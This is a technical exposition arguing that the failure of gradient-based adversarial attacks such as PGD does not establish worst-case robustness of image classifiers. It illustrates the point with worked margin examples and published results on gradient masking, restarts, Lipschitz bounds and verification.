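# Why the failure of local gradient attacks does not establish worst-case adversarial robustness

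## What an attack searches for and what its failure leaves open

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Someone with access to the network can often make it return a wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. Since the mid-2010s they have proposed many defences, which are ways to build or train a network so that such changes stop working. They usually test a defence by attacking it with a search that follows the network's gradients (the slopes of its output with respect to each pixel) towards a wrong label, and they report the share of test pictures for which the search found no adversarial example.

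Results of this kind have often not lasted. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be wrong, and attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluating defences. Part of that difficulty is engineering, but part is logical, because robustness is a claim about every picture the attack is allowed to produce, and a search checks only some of them.

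### Scores, margin and perturbation ball

MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, makes a convenient example. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The network f turns those 784 numbers into ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. If y is the correct digit, the margin at a picture x′ is the score of y minus the highest score of any other digit:

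$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x')$$

If a network scores a handwritten 3 at 6.0 for "3" and 4.5 for "8", and every other digit scores below 4.5, the margin is 1.5. The network is wrong when the margin is zero or negative.

Gradient searches mostly work on a different quantity, the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the ten scores into probabilities that sum to 1 and takes minus the logarithm of the correct digit's probability. A high loss and a wrong answer usually occur together, but not always. If the network errs, the correct digit has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. If the loss exceeds log 10, about 2.30, the correct digit has a probability below 1/10, so some other digit must have a higher one and the network errs. Between those two values, the network may be right or wrong.

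The perturbation ball is the set of pictures an attack is allowed to reach. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which most of this literature uses, the distance between two pictures is the largest change to any one pixel. With ε = 0.1, all 784 pixels may change at once, each by up to a tenth of the brightness range. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also requires the result to be a valid picture, so a pixel that starts at 0 can rise to 0.1 but cannot go below 0. The ball is therefore a 784-dimensional box with 2^784 corners, roughly 10^236, which is too many to check one by one.

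The network is robust at x if the margin stays positive throughout the ball B(x):

$$m(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x)$$

An equivalent question is whether the smallest margin in the ball is above zero. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of methods for proving robustness, sets up the problem this way. An attack looks for a single x′ that breaks the condition. Finding one settles the question, because anyone can run the network on that image, measure how far each pixel moved, and confirm the error without knowing or trusting the method that produced it.

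If an attack finds no adversarial example, the robustness condition may or may not hold. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that an attack cannot guarantee that the ball contains no adversarial examples, because a stronger attack might still find one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry between attacker and defender, since the attacker needs only one way through, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

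The asymmetry also applies to minimum distortion, the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. An attack that finds an error at distance 0.08 proves that the minimum distortion is at most 0.08, but failing to find an error within 0.1 does not establish any lower bound.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that gradients alone allow. It repeats one update:

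$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, α the step size, and Π the projection back into the ball. The attack computes the gradient of the loss at the current picture. Each of its 784 entries gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. With α = 0.01, pixels with positive entries get brighter by 0.01, those with negative entries get darker by the same amount, and those with entries of exactly zero don't change.

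Some pixels may now lie outside the ball, and for the ℓ∞ norm the projection simply clips them. Take a pixel that had brightness 0.50 in the original picture and may therefore range from 0.40 to 0.60. If it stands at 0.595 and its gradient is positive, the step carries it to 0.605 and the projection returns it to 0.60. (The name says descent although the loss goes up; the attack descends on the negative of the loss.)

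Mądry and colleagues start each run at a random point in the ball instead of at the original picture. Each further run from a new random point is called a restart. For MNIST they used ε = 0.3, a much larger ball than the one above, with 40 steps of 0.01. These steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4 in total, less than the ball's width of 0.6. In other experiments they let the attack run until the loss stopped rising. Neither stopping rule depends on whether the ball contains an error. A fixed count stops the run regardless of progress, and a plateau means only that further steps from the current point no longer raise the loss.

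The accuracy reported for a network under attack depends on how the attack searches. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist PGD, and it classified 98.8% of unperturbed test pictures correctly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that takes a single step of size ε, reduced its accuracy to 95.6%. PGD reduced it to 93.2% with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. MNIST has 10,000 test pictures, so FGSM failed on at least 630 that had an adversarial example inside the ball.

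Accuracy for networks of this sort could also fall below 89.3%. On *mnist challenge*, the public leaderboard that the same group opened for attacks on a fixed MNIST network, accuracy was 96.36% under FGSM and 89.62% under 100-step PGD with 50 restarts. An outside entry lowered it to 88.85% in May 2018.

### Certified, true and empirical robust accuracy

Three different percentages go by the name of robust accuracy. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and on which a given attack fails. True robust accuracy is the share for which every point in the ball gets the right answer. Certified robust accuracy is the share for which somebody has a proof of this, usually from a program that bounds the network's scores over the whole ball. For the same network, pictures and ball,

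$$\text{certified} \;\leq\; \text{true} \;\leq\; \text{empirical}$$

A picture with a valid proof of robustness is robust, and a robust picture survives every attack, including the one the tester ran. But a picture can survive that attack without being robust, or be robust without having a proof, as an example with ten invented pictures shows.

| Pictures | Answer without perturbation | PGD | Proof of robustness | Error in the ball? |
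|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | not needed | no | yes |
| 2, 3 | right | finds an error | no | yes |
| 4 | right | finds nothing | no | yes |
| 5, 6 | right | finds nothing | no | no |
| 7 to 10 | right | finds nothing | yes | no |

Empirical robust accuracy is 70%, true robust accuracy is 60% and certified robust accuracy is 40%. The tester never sees the last column, so they can't tell pictures 4, 5 and 6 apart. A better attack might remove picture 4 from the empirical count, but no attack can lower the empirical figure below 60%. Pictures 5 and 6 might be added to the certified count with a better proof method.

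Recent work uses the same ordering. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of attacks, and notes that the second is never lower than the first. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) treat the two figures as lower and upper bounds on the true value. In one of their MNIST examples, combining two proof methods raised the certified share from 22% to 36%, against an upper bound of 48%, so the true value lay between 36% and 48%. Confusingly, they call the share with proofs "empirical robust accuracy", the opposite of the usage here.

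Many papers report error rates instead, which reverses the order. The attack's error rate is the lowest of the three, and the share of pictures without a proof is the highest. In the ten-picture example the figures are 30%, 40% and 60%. Tjeng and colleagues report a real case for an MNIST network at ε = 0.1. PGD found errors on 4.11% of the test pictures, the exact figure was 4.38%, and the best earlier proof method had left 5.82% without a guarantee. PGD had therefore missed errors on 27 of the 10,000 pictures. That gap is small, but a tester with only the PGD result could not have ruled out a much larger one, such as 2,700 pictures.

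Tjeng and colleagues could give an exact figure because their program is a complete verifier, which, given enough time, returns either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for every picture. An incomplete verifier proves robustness for some pictures and leaves the rest undecided, because it analyses a simplified version of the network's behaviour that includes everything the real network can do and some things it cannot. Its failure to find a proof therefore does not show that an adversarial example exists, just as a failed attack does not show that none exists. Li and colleagues point out that complete verification is NP-complete, and in practice testers set a time limit, after which a complete verifier also leaves pictures undecided. Li and colleagues also note that an attack that always found an adversarial example whenever one existed would itself be a complete verifier. Treating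 a failed attack as proof of robustness assumes that the attack has this property, which PGD is not guaranteed to have.

### Gradient masking

A search can fail because a defence has left the model without useful gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "gradient masking" for defences that do this. Its simplest example replaces the neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by its closest match in the training data. This classifier has no gradient to follow, but it still makes errors. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a less obvious version, in which the defender smooths the network around its training pictures. The gradients there drop close to zero and no longer guide an attacker, but the network still makes wrong predictions a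 little further out.

Papernot and colleagues found errors that a direct gradient attack missed. They sent pictures to the target network, recorded only the labels it returned, and trained a second network to imitate it. They then used the imitation's gradients to build adversarial examples and tried them on the target. Against one network, which they had trained on single-step attacks of size 0.15, an attack of size 0.3 using the network's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples built on the imitation succeeded 38.54% of the time. The imitation attack used less information about the target but succeeded nearly four times as often, which makes little sense unless the network's own gradients were a poor guide to its errors. When they trained with perturbations of size 0.3 instead, the imitation attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time at that size. This is encouraging for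 the defence, but a low success rate does not rule out errors that the attack missed.

Later work widened the term. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) applies it to gradients that are too small, too noisy or wrongly directed, whether or not the designer intended them to be. It also shows that masking can inflate CLEVER, a score that estimates minimum distortion from sampled gradients rather than by running an attack. Here, gradient masking means any condition in which a model's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. It can arise in a model with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in two image classifiers trained on voting data to floating-point arithmetic, because the networks often output a confidence of exactly 1, which gave the attack no direction to follow.

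Athalye and colleagues made the problem widely known when they examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, a leading venue for machine learning. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, and none offered a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that results from the way the defence is built. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits that each original paper had set for the attacker. Four of the seven, tested on their own, fell to 0% accuracy.

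Some of those defences contained operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness at test time, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Each problem has a fairly direct remedy, such as replacing the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or averaging the gradient over the randomness. A deterministic network made of ordinary layers has far fewer such problems to fix. The tester can compute its gradient correctly, follow it step by step, and still finish at a picture that the network classifies correctly while an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the ball. Athalye and colleagues distinguish this case from obfuscation that is built into a defence's design, and it is the main concern from here on.

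## How a gradient search misses a nearby error

A gradient gives the slope of a function at one point. The distance from a picture to its nearest error depends on the margin everywhere between the two, and the slope at the picture gives very little information about that. A function of a single number is enough to show how badly a gradient search can fail, and the reader can check every value by hand.

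### A notch in the margin

Let the input be one number t instead of 784 pixels. The original input is 0 and ε = 1, so the perturbation ball is the interval from −1 to 1. Let the margin be

$$m(t) = 1 + 0.5t - 40\,[\,r(t-0.85) - 2r(t-0.9) + r(t-0.95)\,]$$

where r(z) = max(z, 0). This r is the ReLU, the function that many image networks apply between layers, and a network with four such units could compute m exactly on the ball. The terms 1 + 0.5t form a straight line that rises gently to the right. The bracket is zero except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it forms a triangle 0.05 high. Multiplied by 40 and subtracted, the triangle cuts a narrow notch, 2 deep, into the line.

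| t | Margin m(t) | Slope just to the right |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 | 1.425 | −39.5 |
| 0.886 | 0 | −39.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.55 | 40.5 |
| 0.914 | 0 | 40.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.475 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | edge of the ball |

The nearest error is at t ≈ 0.886, within the attack's limit of |t| ≤ 1, but the slope at t = 0 leads an attacker to search in the other direction. At t = 0, the margin is 1 and its slope is 0.5. If that slope held everywhere, the margin would reach zero at t = −2, twice as far as the attack may go, and the input would look comfortably robust.

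Suppose the attacker starts at 0 and takes small steps that lower the margin. The search moves left and stops at the edge of the ball, t = −1, where the margin is still 0.5. Every gradient along the way was exact, and more steps would not change the result.

From any starting point below 0.85, the search moves left to −1. From a point between 0.85 and 0.95 it moves into the notch, and it also does so from a point between 0.95 and 1, because the line there slopes down towards the notch. The error's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which this search reaches it, therefore runs from 0.85 to 1. That is 0.15 of the ball's total width of 2, or 7.5%, so a single run from a random point misses the error 92.5% of the time.

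When only one number varies, checking 101 evenly spaced points would expose the notch without a gradient. A picture has far too many pixels to check this way. Real networks also contain errors that gradient searches miss, and Tjeng and colleagues used an exact solver to find them for 27 MNIST pictures.

### A loss too flat to follow

The search above worked on the margin directly. PGD usually works on cross-entropy, and its gradient is

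$$\nabla L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,(\nabla f_i - \nabla f_y)$$

where p_i is the probability that the network assigns to wrong class i. If the network is very confident in the right answer, every p_i is close to zero and so is the whole gradient. For PGD a small gradient is harmless in itself, because only the signs of its entries matter. But computers store numbers with limited precision and replace very small ones with zero, which leaves the pixel where it is.

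*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic the gradient becomes exactly zero once the correct class's score exceeds the runner-up's by about 103. The threshold is about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic and 744 in 64-bit.

A network can cross that threshold without changing any of its answers, because multiplying all its scores by a positive constant leaves the highest one highest. Multiplying the margin in the worked example by 200 leaves the errors where they were, but it raises the margin at t = 0 to 200. The 32-bit gradient of the cross-entropy there is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. PGD does not move even from 0.87, inside the notch, where the margin is 127. The basin shrinks from 7.5% of the ball to about 2.7%.

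An attacker in this position sees a loss that stays near zero and an accuracy that the attack barely lowers. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss is a quick check. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried this on a defended network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero with the original scores, and PGD achieved little. Dividing the scores by a large enough constant made the same attack far more effective.

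Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, report that the same network classified 81.30% of unperturbed pictures correctly and 79.12% under PGD with cross-entropy. When the attack rescaled the scores at every step, accuracy fell to 40.12%. Both attacks used the same perturbation ball, so about 39 points of the apparent robustness came from the first attack's loss function and arithmetic.

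Yu and Xu also blame rounding errors for failures well below the threshold, where the gradient is inaccurate but not zero. Their remedy rescales the scores at each step so that the correct class always leads by 1. A refined version lowered accuracy by roughly two to three points compared with plain cross-entropy on twelve of the fifteen CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested under the ℓ∞ norm, though this result is more convincing than the rounding-error explanation.

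Yu and Xu found nearly the same accuracy under PGD in 16, 32 and 64 bits on the network they tried. If rounding had caused the attack's weakness, 64-bit arithmetic should have removed it. Rescaling also changes how much weight the gradient gives to each wrong class, which may explain part of the gain.

### A rising loss without a falling margin

With more than two classes, an attack can raise the cross-entropy without getting closer to an error. For example, an attack might produce two altered versions of the same handwritten 3. In version A, all nine wrong digits score 1 below "3", so the margin is 1 and the loss is log(1 + 9e^−1), about 1.46. In version B, "8" scores 0.1 above "3" and the other eight digits score 10 below "3". The margin is −0.1, so the network misclassifies the image, but the loss is only about 0.74. A search for the highest loss ranks A above B, although the network classifies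 A correctly.

The attack seems to be making progress because the loss climbs steadily, and the attacker can notice the problem only by recording the margin as well. The obvious fix is to attack the margin directly. Croce and Hein compared the two objectives on 43 defended networks. Using the best fixed-step version of PGD for each objective, average accuracy was 54.84% under attacks on cross-entropy and 50.42% under attacks on the margin. They also proposed dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect the attack.

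Another fix is to target one wrong class at a time. On one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein's attack reduced accuracy to 48.41% when any wrong answer counted as a success, and to 35.93% when they ran it separately against each of the nine wrong classes.

Attacking the margin does not always help. On all five MNIST networks that Yu and colleagues tested, attacks on plain cross-entropy found slightly more errors than attacks on the margin. One possible reason is that the margin is a difference between two scores, and the gradient of one can outweigh the gradient of the other. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) first attacks the two scores separately, raising the highest wrong score or lowering the correct one, and then switches to the full margin.

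### Stopping at a correct answer

Even with the right objective, a search can stop, as in the worked example, at a point that no small step improves and that the network still classifies correctly. The attacker sees only that the loss has levelled off. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) attributes this partly to the conflict between raising one class and lowering another, and partly to the irregular shape of the loss. The later *SDM* (2026) runs the attack in stages with different losses, starting each stage where the last one stopped. A new starting point can also help, as can a search that does not use gradient descent. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) built such a search for ReLU networks in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, and it reduced accuracy to a level similar to or significantly lower than PGD did.

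In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attack gets stuck by removing the limit on the perturbation and running the attack again. Errors must then exist somewhere, since the attack may turn the picture into one of any other class. If it still fails, the search has missed them. They ran this test on six published defences, with ten pictures each, and for every defence the attack failed on at least two of the ten. This shows that the attack can get stuck when errors certainly exist, though it does not prove that the original, much smaller balls contained errors.

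The test is one of six that they propose. The others look for

- gradients that are zero or that the program cannot compute,
- a loss that fluctuates wildly around the picture,
- an error that the attack visited but did not return,
- a loss that was still improving when the attack stopped,
- an attack that fools a stand-in network but not the real one.

None of the six checks would flag a problem in the worked example, even though the search misses the error at 0.886. The gradient at 0 is exact and steady, the run settles at −1 without passing through an error, and the attack uses no stand-in model. With the limit removed, the search continues to t = −2 and finds an error there. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no check flags a problem.

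### Slopes that hold only over a short distance

In the worked example, the slope jumps from 0.5 to −39.5 at t = 0.85. Slope changes are routine in ReLU networks, though usually smaller. A ReLU unit with a negative input outputs zero and contributes nothing to the gradient, but a perturbation can make its input positive and activate it. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, counted these switches in a small CIFAR-10 network. A single-step attack of size 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values. The gradient at the original image therefore described a somewhat different calculation from the one that produced the output for the perturbed image.

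When this happens, a step raises the loss much less than the slope implied. Smaller steps help, because the attack then recomputes the gradient before the slope has changed much. Lee and Chandrakasan also replaced the ReLU and max-pooling units with smooth approximations when computing gradients. On one network for recognising house numbers, this lowered accuracy under the single-step attack from 49.74% to 39.69%. It made little difference under PGD, which already takes small steps (4.06% against 3.79%).

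*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* constructs an extreme case by rounding every pixel up to one of 255 brightness levels before the picture enters the network. The network remains about as sensitive to changes in the picture as before, but the rounding function is a staircase, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp restores a gradient only on the ramps. If a ramp takes up a fifth of each step, the gradient is still zero over the other four-fifths. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and still apply it when checking the network's output.

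If the slope of a loss changes erratically from point to point, the usual fix is to average the gradient over many nearby points. This works if the fluctuations hide a useful trend. It would not reveal the notch in the worked example, because the average slope from 0.85 to 0.95 is 0.5, the same as on the rest of the line.

### Steps that overshoot or cycle

A search can start inside the basin that contains an error and still miss it. Suppose the attack in the worked example now uses PGD's signed steps, with a fixed size of 0.1, and starts from t = 0.88. The margin there is 0.24 and falls to the right, so the attack moves to 0.98. There the margin falls to the left, so the attack moves back to 0.88. It repeats these two moves indefinitely, jumping over the errors between 0.886 and 0.914 each time. Halving the step to 0.05 produces another cycle, between 0.88 and 0.93. A step of 0.025 takes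 the attack to 0.905, which is an error.

With a step size of 0.03, the attack alternates between 0.88, where the answer is right, and 0.91, where it is wrong. After any even number of steps it is at 0.88, so a program that checks only the final point reports that the attack failed. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code of the four attack libraries that were most widely used at the time. The fix is to keep the best point from the whole run.

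Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to adjust the step size automatically, starting at 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, and then resumes from the best point so far. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks, but average accuracy under attack was only slightly lower than with the strongest single version, at 54.00% compared with 54.84%. Changing the loss made a bigger difference. In the worked example, Auto-PGD would still go from 0 to −1 and stay there, because smaller steps do not move a search into another basin.

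Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that PGD with a fixed step size often cycles between a few points on the boundary of the ball. The gradient points out of the ball, the projection moves the picture back onto a face, and the next step along that face overshoots in the opposite direction.

For a deterministic network, PGD's next point depends only on the current one, so once a run returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same sequence. A program can stop there to save computing time and still report the same result as the full run. On eight of twelve defended networks, stopping early cut the number of steps by about 90% or more, from a budget of 1,000 per picture. On two it saved less than 2%. When PGD did fool a network, it typically needed only two or three steps. A 1,000-step attack may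 therefore spend most of its steps revisiting the same few points, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how much of the ball it has searched.

Doldo and colleagues observe that cycles often form when a picture is robust. However, a cycle can also form when a picture is not robust, as the one between 0.88 and 0.98 shows. Once a run repeats a point, it will never find an error, but a run with another start or step size might.

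They also report that fixed-step PGD left lower accuracy than Auto-PGD on five of seven networks. On one of these five, accuracy was 62.02% under fixed-step PGD and 69.35% under Auto-PGD. But Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% under Auto-PGD on what appears to be the same network, with the same clean accuracy and ε, so the comparison probably understates Auto-PGD's strength.

### Poor searches and networks that are hard to search

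Some of these failures occur on undefended networks. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network with standard training and attacked it with PGD at ε = 4/255, which left 6.26% accuracy. They then reran the attack on the images the network still classified correctly, targeting the second most likely class so that the loss was no longer close to zero, and accuracy fell to 0.10%. The original attack had the same total number of starts, so the additional errors were not due to more attempts. The gap was modest because undefended networks have so many errors that even a poor search usually finds one.

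Training can widen the gap by making the remaining errors harder for a gradient search to find. This happened with the network that Papernot and colleagues trained on single-step attacks and with the CIFAR-10 network that had nearly 40 points of false robustness.

To tell the two situations apart, researchers have to change the search and leave the network unchanged. When Pintor and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 against one published defence, accuracy fell from 48% to 0%, so the original test had stopped too soon. Another defence had an extremely jagged loss, and they had to average gradients over 2,000 nearby points and make other fixes to the attack to bring accuracy down from 67% to 9%.

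Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with unusually strong weight decay, a routine technique that keeps a network's weights small and is not meant as a defence. After five steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), it kept 7.11% accuracy, against 0.12% for a network trained without weight decay. A tester who stopped there might have credited weight decay with some robustness. After 100 steps, the network with weight decay was also below 0.1%.

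## What more restarts and more computation can prove

To prove robustness from a failed attack, the tester needs some fact that extends the result from the images the attack visited to the rest of the ball. More restarts are the easiest thing to try, and a short calculation shows how much they add.

### Restarts

Let p be the fraction of starting points in the ball from which the attack reaches an error. In the one-dimensional example p was 0.075. A run from a random point misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all miss with probability

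$$(1-p)^n$$

For p = 0.05, the chance that every restart misses the error is about 36% after 20 restarts and 0.6% after 100. For p = 0.001, it is still 90% after 100. If the tester could prove that p is at least 0.05 whenever the ball contains an error, 100 failed restarts would be strong evidence of robustness, and 1,000 would leave almost no doubt. PGD guarantees no such minimum, and without one, no number of restarts is enough to establish robustness. For any n, all n runs will miss an error with p = 1/(100n) about 99% of the time.

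The same calculation gives an upper limit on p after n failures. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 3/n, the value at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance. For 100,000 failures the limit is about 0.00003, so the tester can be fairly confident that no error has a basin covering more than 0.003% of the ball. An error with a smaller basin could still exist. If its basin covered 0.001% of the ball, all 100,000 runs would miss it more than a third of the time.

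In a test set, p also differs from picture to picture. Suppose 100 pictures all have an error in the ball, and p is 0.2 for half of them and 0.0001 for the other half. On average, the attack breaks between 49 and 50 of them in 20 restarts, and between 50 and 51 in 100 restarts. A tester who plots accuracy against the number of restarts sees the curve flatten and may conclude that the attack has broken every picture that has an error, although it has missed about half of them.

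Basins can be far smaller than this. Replace the single number t of the earlier example with ten numbers, each between −1 and 1, and let d be the largest distance of any of them from 0.9. Let the margin be

$$m = 1 - 0.5d - 2\,r(1-20d)$$

where r is again the ReLU function. The last term is zero unless all ten numbers lie within 0.05 of 0.9. Elsewhere the margin is 1 − 0.5d, which never falls below 0.05 because d is at most 1.9. When all ten numbers equal 0.9, the margin is −1 and the classifier errs.

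Outside the notch the margin falls as d grows, so a search that lowers the margin moves away from the error and can succeed only if it starts inside the notch. A random start has a 5% chance of putting any one number between 0.85 and 0.95. The chance of putting all ten there is 0.05^10, about 10^−13, so p is at most that. For a 95% chance of finding this error, an attacker needs about 3 × 10^13 restarts, which would take nearly a year at a million restarts per second.

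Experiments would have to show whether trained networks contain errors like this one. A restart tests only the points along one path, but the formula describes the whole ball, so anyone who reads it can find this error at once by setting all ten numbers to 0.9.

### Bounds on the slope

One useful fact about a whole region is a limit on how fast the margin can change there. Suppose someone has proved that, between any two pictures in the ball, the margin changes by at most L times the distance between them. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant, and *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes it loosely as a bound on the slope. At distance s from the original picture x, the margin is then at least m(x) − Ls. This is positive as long as

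$$s < \frac{m(x)}{L}$$

so no error in the ball can lie closer than m(x)/L, and nobody has to search for one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proves a version that treats each wrong class separately. It divides the correct class's lead over that class by a bound on the slope of the lead, and the smallest of the results is the safe radius.

In the one-dimensional example, the margin at 0 is 1 and the steepest slope anywhere in the ball is 40.5, which certifies a radius of 1/40.5, or about 0.025. The nearest error is at 0.886, about 36 times as far away. A proof that covers only the smaller ball of radius 0.85 can use a slope bound of 0.5. The margin divided by this bound, m/L, is 2, but the certified radius is only 0.85 because the bound doesn't hold beyond that. The gradient attack that started at 0 measured the same slope of 0.5 but certified nothing, because there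 was no guarantee that the slope would stay the same.

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) recommends local bounds because a global bound mostly reflects the places where a classifier's scores change sharply. An ideal robust classifier has scores that are nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between classes.

For images, L must also account for all the pixels changing at once. Under the ℓ∞ norm, L must be at least the maximum, over the ball, of the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If each of 784 pixels has a slope of at most 0.05, that sum can reach 39.2, and with L = 39.2 a margin of 1.5 certifies a radius of only 0.038.

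The simplest way to obtain L for a deep network is to multiply bounds on the slope of each layer. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that this often certifies a radius close to zero. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) explains that training can reduce the problem if it keeps the slope bound small and includes the certificate in the loss.

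A failed gradient attack proves robustness in one case, when the classifier is linear and has two classes. The gradient of the margin is then the same everywhere, so a single signed step of size ε reaches the lowest margin in the ball. If the classifier is still correct at that point, it is correct throughout the ball.

For other networks, L can be estimated by computing gradients at many random points and taking the steepest. CLEVER, the score mentioned earlier, extrapolates from the steepest slopes in such samples. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Like random restarts, the samples can all miss a small region. The notch in the one-dimensional example takes up 5% of the ball, so 20 random samples all miss it 36% of the time. Every sampled slope is then 0.5, so CLEVER has nothing steeper to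 extrapolate from and the whole ball looks safe.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) defends the score by arguing that many random samples are likely to escape a region of masked gradients. This argument is reasonable when the masking affects only the picture's immediate surroundings, but it does not address a small steep region that the samples miss. Still, Weng and colleagues found that CLEVER was close to the exact minimum distortion on small networks, so it can be a good estimate, though it is not a guarantee.

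With a proven value for L, a finite number of samples can prove robustness. Suppose a tester checks 41 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, finds a margin of at least 1 at each, and knows that L is 40.5. Each point certifies about 0.0247 on either side, and every point in the interval is within 0.0244 of a sample, so the samples cover the interval. For an input of ten numbers, the same spacing takes 41^10 points, about 10^16, and for 784 pixels, about 10^1264.

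### Convergence to a local maximum

A theorem about the search could also help, if it guaranteed that the attack finds the worst picture in the ball. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved what they believed to be the first convergence result for an attack of this kind. Their theorem assumes that

- the network has one hidden layer of softplus units (a smooth version of the ReLU) and a single output number,
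- its weights still have their random initial values, before any training,
- the width of the hidden layer is at least of the order of d^(5/2), where d is the number of inputs,
- the loss is the squared difference between output and target, and that difference stays away from zero throughout the ball,
- the ball uses the ℓ2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance), and its radius is below a threshold that shrinks slowly as the network gets wider,
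- the attack starts at a random point in the ball and its step size η is small enough.

Under these conditions, the attack with high probability reaches the surface of the ball and comes within a distance on the order of √η of a local maximum of the loss. This takes at most on the order of 1/η² steps. The proof shows that the gradient does not vanish inside the ball, so the attack keeps moving until it reaches the surface. There it meets no saddle points (places that are flat without being a maximum or a minimum) and does not get stuck near local minima. Ignoring constants, d^(5/2) hidden units is about 17 million for a 784-pixel picture.

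A local maximum is the highest point only in its own neighbourhood. The search in the one-dimensional example also converges, to t = −1, but misses the error at 0.9. Convergence to a local maximum therefore does not limit how much error a search can miss.

A second theorem by Deng and colleagues is closer to what a tester needs. If the radius is below a still smaller threshold, then with high probability the surface has only one local maximum, which is also the global one. The attack then approaches the highest loss in the ball. Much as in the linear case, this happens because the gradients in a small enough ball all point in nearly the same direction.

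Both theorems apply to a network before training, when there is no reason to test its robustness. Deng and colleagues expect the loss to become much more complicated as training moves the weights away from their random starting values. In their experiments on MNIST, many rounds of adversarial training (training on the attack's own examples) made it much harder for the attack to escape the worst starting points. They also cite the claim by Mądry and colleagues that different local maxima usually have similar losses. If that were true of every maximum in the ball, the loss at any local maximum would be close to the global maximum, but the claim is based on experiments and the convergence proof does not support it.

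### The cost of an exact answer

In principle, the lowest margin of a ReLU network can always be computed exactly. For any fixed pattern of active units, the network is linear, and linear programming finds the lowest margin for that pattern. The one-dimensional example has four linear pieces, and checking each of them gives the lowest margin, −0.55 at t = 0.9. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that this kind of question is solvable in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. Without a limit, n units can have up to 2^n patterns, which is about 10^90 for 300 units.

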